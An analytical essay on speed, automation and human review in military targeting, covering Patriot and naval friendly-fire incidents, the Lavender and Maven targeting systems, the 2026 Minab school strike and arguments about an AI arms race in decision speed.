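where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For 150 km, the longest range that the United Nations allowed Iraq, the answer is 175 seconds. Suppose that the radar found the missile 60 seconds after launch and the interceptor had to leave 40 seconds before impact. The crew and the computers then had about 75 seconds between them to track it, identify it and decide. The general who called in Hawley described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

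### How the Patriots hit two friendly jets

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot units had no general air defence role in the war but were allowed to defend themselves against such missiles, and the crew fired. Identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies, should have protected the Tornado. The Defense Science Board found that IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises before the war. Data links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

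The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide. The board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the jet's flight path was changing. In terms of Wald's test, further observations would have added new information instead of repeating the same error.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes that this officer only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries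 were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 instead and hit it.

In 2005, Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, suggested that Patriot radars close to one another were picking up each other's signals and creating false targets, which fits Hawley's later account. Postol also faulted the interceptors' homing devices for turning towards aircraft whose paths differed greatly from those of the supposed targets.

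The F/A-18 case involved both a safety problem and a control problem. The system misidentified what was in the sky, and the officer in charge did not know that the order would make it fire. The human check failed because a single action both prepared the launchers and released them. A separate command to fire would have added a few seconds at most and kept the decision with the officer.

### Crews trained to trust the system

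Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that several operational tests had shown before the mistakes that the software could misclassify what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix this, and the people who wrote the training and operating procedures did not pass on the warning. Patriot units instead had a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Army investigators criticised training that consisted of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

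Hawley warns against blaming the operators, who did as their instructors had taught them. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew has the authority to intervene. Hawley has some stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same view. It found that crews had learned to trust the software and used a "largely automatic" procedure, and it recommended giving operators more control.

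The 18% figure is the share of Patriot shots aimed at friendly aircraft, not the chance that a Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft flying past. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million and the system made a fatal error once in a million, one would expect two false engagements, which is 18% of the total when added to the nine engagements of real missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same error rate would have produced a share of about 0.2%. The Board similarly said that the automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

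### The cost of slowing the Patriot down

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the effect of the delay on missile defence was never tested.

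On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to intercept it to the way the Patriot air defence system's computer counted time. After running continuously for 100 hours, its clock was off by about a third of a second. The radar therefore searched almost 700 metres from the right place and lost the Scud, so the battery never fired. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, and fielding it sooner would have saved lives.

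### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In the best-documented recent case, a person approved the shots that a US cruiser fired at two US fighter jets. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December local time), the cruiser fired a missile at an F/A-18F coming in to land on the carrier. Both crew members ejected before the missile destroyed the jet. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

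The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, the problems built up over several hours. The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had no working Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Later, the cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The last jets showed up as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

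Other sources of information had also failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that showed old replies or failed to match them with radar tracks. The sailors monitoring the displays did not know it wasn't working. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had radar problems.

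Sailors who wrongly believe that their IFF works will read far too much into a target's silence, however long they watch. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the system misses half of the replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile, which makes it very weak evidence about the target.

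People were too slow to stop the shooting once it started. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled as a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire, long after both missiles had flown. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot.

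The investigators found that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles the misplaced trust in the Patriot units, although the ship's equipment did not recommend firing. The crew trusted it to recognise friendly aircraft, which it had stopped doing.

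Poor preparation made all this worse. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that day's strikes. A strike group official quoted by Air Force Times wished the ships' joint exercise had lasted longer than two days, because they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to training, teamwork and a lack of challenge within the crew, and leaves out the faulty equipment. But Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system. That suggests the equipment was more than a minor factor.

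### USS *Vincennes*, July 1988

The crew of the *Vincennes*, a cruiser of the same class, made a worse mistake despite having better data. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

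Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time, sailors reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The military code that a sailor reported probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty's team thought that stress had played a large part in these errors, along with the crew's unconscious tendency to make the data fit the attack they expected.

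The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust the machine more. Within seconds, software that compared successive altitudes would have contradicted the report that the aircraft was descending. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* followed the same aircraft and judged it harmless, so a person could get the answer right in the time available. It is much less certain that extra time would have helped the *Vincennes* crew, because they had already misread several readings in the same direction, and an observer who does that tends to grow more confident with each new reading.

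### The shootdowns of 2026

Investigators have published no findings on the causes of two friendly-fire incidents in the war between the United States and Iran. On 2 March 2026, U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later cited unnamed people who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible and no longer thought a ground-based missile was the most likely cause.

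New Lines Magazine nevertheless treated a Kuwaiti Patriot as the probable cause and the incident as a sign of the dangers of AI. If the unnamed sources are right, a pilot fired. Even if they are wrong, a Patriot launch alone would not show that AI or haste had caused the mistake. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses, but that listing does not establish whether a pilot or a Patriot shot them down.

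On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Nobody has said publicly how the other crew identified the jet, how long they had to decide or what their equipment showed. The incident may prove relevant to automation, but there is no reason yet to assume so.

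### Would a slower system have prevented them?

The table compares the four older cases by the time available, the quality of the data, the crew's training and what the crew trusted. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened if the crew or the system had waited longer to fire.

| Case | Time to decide | Data | Training and trust | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
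| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | No friendly reply; wrong classification | Crews learned to fire early and trust the software | Probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Short | False missile track | Officer did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" | Only with a check against another sensor |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Enough, according to the Navy | IFF and data link faulty | Little joint training; crew assumed that IFF worked | Perhaps, if someone had challenged the captain |
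| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 3 min 40 s | Correct, but misread | Crew trusted spoken reports over the display | Doubtful |

The Tornado is the only case in which waiting would clearly have helped. IFF that crews could rely on would probably have saved the Tornado and both jets near the *Gettysburg* without adding delay. For the F/A-18 in Iraq, the obvious remedies were filtering out the interference and separating "ready" from "fire".

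Speed can still be partly to blame, because bad data leads to a false engagement only if nobody notices the error in time, and a crew with a minute has fewer chances to notice it than one with an hour. A working link to a radar plane could have given either Patriot crew data that contradicted their system's picture, but somebody would still have needed a few seconds to look at it. The Army had also trained the Patriot crews as if every engagement were the most urgent kind, which discouraged them from using the minute they had.

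A delay could also have applied to only some engagements. Of the 11 American Patriot engagements, ten were against tracks that the system had classified as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real. The other was against the Tornado, which had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. A rule that made crews wait before firing at anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado and done no harm in that war. The same delay for ballistic missiles would have put nine successful interceptions at risk to prevent one mistake. Commanders could not have known these numbers in advance, but they did know that Iraq had ballistic missiles and that many coalition aircraft were flying.

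### Close-in defences

Some automatic weapons work at such short range that nobody could operate them by hand. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, US officials told CNN. At 300 m/s, a missile covers a mile in a little over 5 seconds, so the ship would have been hit before a crew that needed 15 seconds could approve the shot.

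The 1987 attack on the frigate USS *Stark* is an example of the opposite failure. Two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx gun was on standby. The crew had full control over the gun, but it could not stop the missiles in that mode. It might not have stopped them even if it had been active, because the ship's own structure blocked part of its field of fire.

Phalanx guns have also hit the wrong things.

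- In an exercise in 1989, the gun on USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone and kept firing at it as it fell. Some of the rounds hit USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer.
- During an Iraqi missile attack in 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The automatic Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff, and four rounds struck the *Missouri*. Nobody died.
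- In 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators blamed an officer who had ordered the gun to fire too early.

In each case, the gun was firing at or near something it was meant to detect, and the victim was close by. These accidents differ from that of the *Vincennes*, where a missile hit an airliner several miles away. Phalanx has an effective range of only about 1.5 km, and few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship at missile speed inside that distance. In terms of the earlier calculation, a fast incoming track is very likely to be hostile, and a wrong shot usually has little to hit. People can also reduce the risk in advance by keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of the gun's arc or by switching it off, but a ship with its gun off may be hit by a missile the gun could have stopped,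 as may have happened to the *Stark*.

Active protection systems leave even less time. Israel's Trophy made its first combat interception in March 2011, stopping a projectile fired at a tank near Gaza. A tank crew can choose when to switch such a system on and how close to the tank their own infantry may walk.

The public record therefore supports automatic firing at very short range against targets that are hard to mistake for anything else. It is too incomplete to give an error rate, because nobody outside the armed forces knows how many hours Phalanx guns have spent in automatic mode, or how often a crew stopped one from firing at something harmless. The Patriot's nine interceptions also support automation, but the Patriot is a longer-range system and operated among thousands of friendly flights.

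### The limits of accident evidence

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they were shooting at a jet. Hindsight bias may also have affected the Navy's finding that people had enough time and information to save the jets near the *Gettysburg*. The investigators could study each display for months, knowing which tracks were friendly, while the sailors had to pick out the important reports when they believed that missiles were approaching.

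The numbers are also very small. If one treats the 11 Patriot engagements as independent samples, two mistakes are compatible with a true share of friendly fire anywhere from about 2% to 52%, with a 95% confidence interval. Even nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, using a one-sided 95% bound. Later reviews can also lower the count of successes. During the 1991 war, President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with destroying 41 of 42 Scuds, but in 1992 a congressional panel put the number at no more than four out of 47. The 2003 count is more trustworthy because other sensors observed eight of the nine interceptions.

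Secrecy limits outside checks on these investigations. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The Navy blacked out much of the *Gettysburg* report, including the accountability measures. The services and their contractors also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that two of the main failings went beyond its product.

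The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a record of correct decisions. Investigators examine in detail the two jets that the *Gettysburg* fired at, but say much less about a third that the crew tracked as a target and did not fire at. Hawley heard only anecdotes about several near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991. Nobody has published how many times crews overruled a false alarm during the Houthi attacks, or how often they wrongly hesitated over a real missile. Combat systems already record much of what their crews see, as the system on the *Vincennes* did in 1988. If the Navy counted the false targets that its crews rejected as well as those they fired at, it could estimate what share of mistakes human review catches, and whether that share falls when crews have less time.

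## The record of faster targeting in Gaza and Iran

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* believed that a missile would hit a ship if they waited. This kind of time pressure is inherent, because the speed of the incoming weapon sets the deadline. Staff officers approving a list of buildings to bomb may be just as hurried, but their time pressure is usually chosen, because their own commanders have decided how many targets to strike and by when. A rough test is whether the force could deal with the target a day later, which is possible for a barracks but not for an incoming missile.

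Mobile targets, such as the Serb tanks in Kosovo, fall in between. A commander who opens a war with a surprise attack also has good reason to hit many targets before the enemy can disperse. But someone chose the date of the attack and the length of the target list, and the staff can check the fixed targets beforehand. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed argues that acceleration is a political choice, and that delay can look like incompetence once an organisation expects speed.

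AI systems that propose targets for human approval mostly work under time pressure that their users have chosen. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) write in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that commanders want such tools especially at the operational level of war, where they must combine a lot of information quickly. The operational level covers whole campaigns, and few decisions at that level must be made within seconds.

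### Lavender in Gaza

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) names the Gospel and Lavender as prominent examples of targeting systems in media reports on Gaza. According to those reports, the Gospel proposes buildings as targets and Lavender proposes people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that its target-production system had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021. He said the military had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza, which makes the 2021 rate about 730 times higher.

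Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from one investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked with AI targeting told him that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

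The officers also said they knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Intelligence staff got that figure about two weeks into the war by manually checking a random sample of several hundred marked people, and the army then approved wide use of the system. If the sample was 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7% and 13%. A larger uncertainty is whom the checkers counted as a militant. Abraham's sources described wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. An officer who checked only whether the target was male would miss most of these errors.

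The Israeli military rejected much of this account in a statement printed by The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database was not a list of people approved for attack and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The statement included no review times or error rates.

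The two accounts conflict directly about what the software does. They conflict less about the review, because orders can require an independent examination even if hurried officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Determining how officers actually reviewed targets would require records of what they opened and for how long, which the military has not published.

The officers' figures show why anyone would accept such a short check. Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 20 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in under two days. At half an hour each, the same officers would need nearly four months. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

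Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under that rule, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone. The military replied that it assesses expected harm to civilians separately for each target.

### What volume does to errors and review

A higher volume of proposals produces more mistakes even if the software is no less accurate. If 1% of proposals are wrong, 20 proposals a day yield one error in five days, while 1,000 a day yield ten errors every day. How many of these become wrong strikes depends on the reviewers:

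wrong approvals per day = proposals × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch).

In a hypothetical headquarters, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day. The share of errors they catch is an assumed figure that falls as they spend less time on each target.

| Proposals per day | Wrong proposals | Review time for each | Share caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 5 days | 4 hours | 80% | 1 in 25 days |
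| 100 | 1 a day | 48 minutes | 60% | 2 in 5 days |
| 1,000 | 10 a day | 4.8 minutes | 20% | 8 a day |

Proposals increase 50-fold from the first row to the last, but wrong approvals increase 200-fold. The 200-fold figure depends on the assumed catch rates, and nobody has published real ones. If reviewers caught the same share of wrong proposals at every pace, wrong approvals would also increase 50-fold. To keep four hours for each of 1,000 targets, the headquarters would need 500 reviewers.

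The calculation also counts errors per day, but a defender of faster targeting might reasonably count them per target. If a force is going to strike the same 1,000 targets whether it takes a day or seven weeks, producing the list faster makes the errors happen sooner but adds to them only through the shorter review. Speed also adds errors when it lets a force strike targets it would otherwise have left alone. Kochavi's figures suggest this can happen on a large scale, since an army that finds 50 targets a year in a territory cannot bomb 100 new ones there every day.

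### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US publicly said that Maven had helped pick targets for particular strikes. The attacks killed a civilian named Abdul-Rahman. Newswav describes him as the first known civilian killed in strikes that the US military acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI.

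The campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. Nobody has published the share of those strikes that were mistaken, but a 1% error rate would mean about 130 mistaken strikes, and a 0.1% rate about 13.

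The size of the speed gain is unclear. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record of Mr. Cameron Stanley*, says the work went "from days into seconds" in one paragraph and "from weeks to hours" in another. Bloomberg's sources said it went from hours to minutes. The three figures probably refer to different parts of the work, such as producing a proposal, agreeing on it between headquarters and compiling a list. A person cannot carefully check a building in a few seconds, so the fastest figure presumably covers only what the software does.

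US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate gives an idea of the staff's workload, but it doesn't show how long anyone reviewed each target, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets long in advance. Bloomberg reported that an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. When the target is a fixed building, that kind of time pressure comes from the choice of when to attack.

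Reports differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, contributed to the campaign in Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "target identification" among other things. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps find points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

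### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. AP (2026) called the strike the deadliest reported of the war and noted in July that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame.

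The school building stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, shows that a wall appeared between the two between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Just Security notes that the IRGC buildings on the same block were lawful targets, so the legal and factual dispute concerns only the school building.

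US records were apparently never updated. In a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a person familiar with the strike said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, in 2019 according to Bloomberg. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that targeting staff missed the analyst's note because it was in a system that was not connected to the one they used. As Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out, the people checking the target therefore had little reason to doubt it unless someone compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

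The most specific claims about AI come from Bloomberg's investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, Maven recommended it as a target on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan's longer summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. The title overstates the article's contents, which list outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI.

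Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Both sides could be right about the facts. If staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data, but Palantir had never built it to do so, nobody was checking.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, so the investigation had established nothing publicly about AI's part in the strike. Lawmakers said that the officer in charge had submitted a first version of the findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The main claims about AI's part rest on very different kinds of evidence.

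| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | UN mission; preliminary Pentagon assessment, according to press reports | Strong |
| US records wrongly listed the site as military | Unnamed officials in several news reports; satellite images show a separate school | Strong, though the records are secret |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg | Plausible, not officially confirmed |
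| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | The same people | A judgement that the full report could support or undercut |
| A person approved the strike | Central Command's general policy; the opinion of retired general David Petraeus | Likely, but no record is public |
| Claude selected the school | No public evidence | Speculation |

How much the pace contributed is also uncertain. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, relays reports that the data was not re-verified because the opening phase moved so fast. But the entry had already been wrong for about ten years when that phase began. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to order a new photograph or search another database, since rereading the same entry would have given the same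 wrong answer.

The military had also cut the staff most likely to do this. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the Minab site. The staff cuts were separate from the adoption of Maven, but their effects compound. In the invented headquarters above, going from ten reviewers to one reduces the time available for each of 1,000 proposals from 4.8 minutes to 29 seconds.

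### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

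Armed forces usually answer such worries by pointing to human approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. Retired general David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the most important question is whether AI assists the kill chain or runs it. Critics doubt that an approval step is enough to separate the two. Access Now, a digital-rights group, argues that when AI makes target identification fast and routine enough, any human review risks becoming a rubber stamp.

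The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Cooper's statement would hold even if an officer approved a target after 20 seconds, or studied it for an hour but saw only the database entry that the software used. In both cases a person decides but has almost no chance of catching the error. Approval gives real control when the officer has information that could show that the software is wrong, enough time to examine it and the authority to refuse. Proposals for minimum review times address only the second condition.

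The hearing gave less evidence of how often human approval fails. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Experiments on automation bias give some reason for concern, but they have not measured how many wrong targets military reviewers approve under pressure. The Minab strike is a single case. If Bloomberg's sources are right, it shows that a wrong target can pass through Maven and human approval, but not how many wrong targets reviewers stopped that day.

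### The case for faster data fusion

Defenders of faster data fusion, which combines information from many sources into one picture, claim that it also makes targeting more accurate and so protects civilians. Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. Stanley writes that advanced AI often searches large datasets more accurately than an analyst working alone, and describes analysts who used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video. The claim is plausible because tired people miss things.

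Minab is arguably the best example in their favour. The US military had the information that would have saved the school, but it was in the wrong system. Software that connected the analyst's note to the target file could have stopped the strike without slowing anything down. The record was about ten years out of date, and Maven saved minutes in compiling the list but did not update the record. Erfan reports that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Nobody has published how many bad targets the function catches or how often it raises false alarms.

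Speed can also protect civilians directly. Stanley's statement mentions Iranian drones and missiles aimed at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Destroying a launcher before it fires spares people near its target, and the time pressure comes mostly from the situation itself. This argument would be stronger if the Pentagon said how many of the 13,000 targets were such launchers. It is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for over a decade.

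The public evidence for the accuracy claim is thin. Stanley gives detailed figures for targets, users and data consumption but none for mistaken strikes or civilian deaths. The viability scores in the Air Force's planning trials did not measure the risk to civilians either. If a force strikes 50 times as many targets, its error rate must fall to a fiftieth of what it was to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. For a fixed list of targets, though, any gain in accuracy would save lives, so the claim deserves a proper test.

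### Proof about a classified system

Satellite images and missile fragments are the strongest evidence that outsiders can get, because they don't depend on anyone's word. They can show that a school had its own wall and that an American weapon hit the school, but not why the school was on a target list.

Insiders can describe only what they saw themselves. The accounts of six officers cannot represent every unit in Gaza, and officers who talk to journalists are probably more troubled by what they saw than those who do not. Agreement between news reports strengthens the evidence when their sources are independent. Several news organisations with their own sources reported that the data used at Minab was outdated, so that finding is fairly solid. The claim that Maven recommended the school as a target appears in many places but mostly traces back to Bloomberg, so the repetition adds little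 evidence.

The Pentagon can count its own strikes, so Stanley's figure of 13,000 is probably about right. His claim of "days into seconds" is harder to assess, because he gave no starting or finishing point, was testifying to win support for expanding the programme, and cannot be checked by outsiders. Cooper's assurance describes a policy and is not evidence that a particular officer examined a particular target. Similarly, the Israeli military's denial is good evidence of what its rules require but weaker evidence of what its officers did.

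Even the armed forces may not know whether AI contributed to a strike. When asked about the 2024 strikes in Iraq, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press. For Minab, a log of who opened the target file, for how long and with which images would show how much control the approving officer had. To estimate an error rate, independent analysts would have to recheck a random sample of targets, including ones that reviewers rejected. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did a version of this with Lavender in the second week of the war, using several hundred names.

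## War games and the argument about an arms race in speed

Based on public information, two automated forces have not yet fought each other in a war at a pace their commanders could not follow. In Gaza and Iran, the side with the targeting software mostly set its own pace. Concern about such a fight therefore rests on reasoning and war games, supported by a comparison with the stock market.

### The fear of being slower

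In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions than its people, "even if they're bad". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, treats this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If one navy automates to react sooner, its rival has less time and may automate as well. The two navies may end up as evenly matched as before, with less human control on both sides. A state's forces could also act faster than its political leaders can give orders, which would make a war harder to limit or end.

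Scharre does not call this competition an arms race in the usual sense. Scholars identify arms races by abnormal growth in military budgets, often above 10% a year, but AI research was only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 2020. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that several states are now spending more on autonomous systems, so the competition may meet that test today. The paper adds that arms races do not reliably cause war.

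Scharre also warns of a race to field weapons before testing them properly. During development of the US military's V-22 tiltrotor aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can skip tests even without a rival to race against, though a rival would presumably make the problem worse.

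In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear weapons. He expects states to take more risks with AI if they doubt their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing a fast conventional war before it has time to think might decide to launch nuclear weapons as soon as its sensors report an attack, or authorise local commanders in advance to launch them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites earlier work by Horowitz on the more direct danger that fast autonomous weapons could destroy a state's command centres or nuclear weapons before it reacts.

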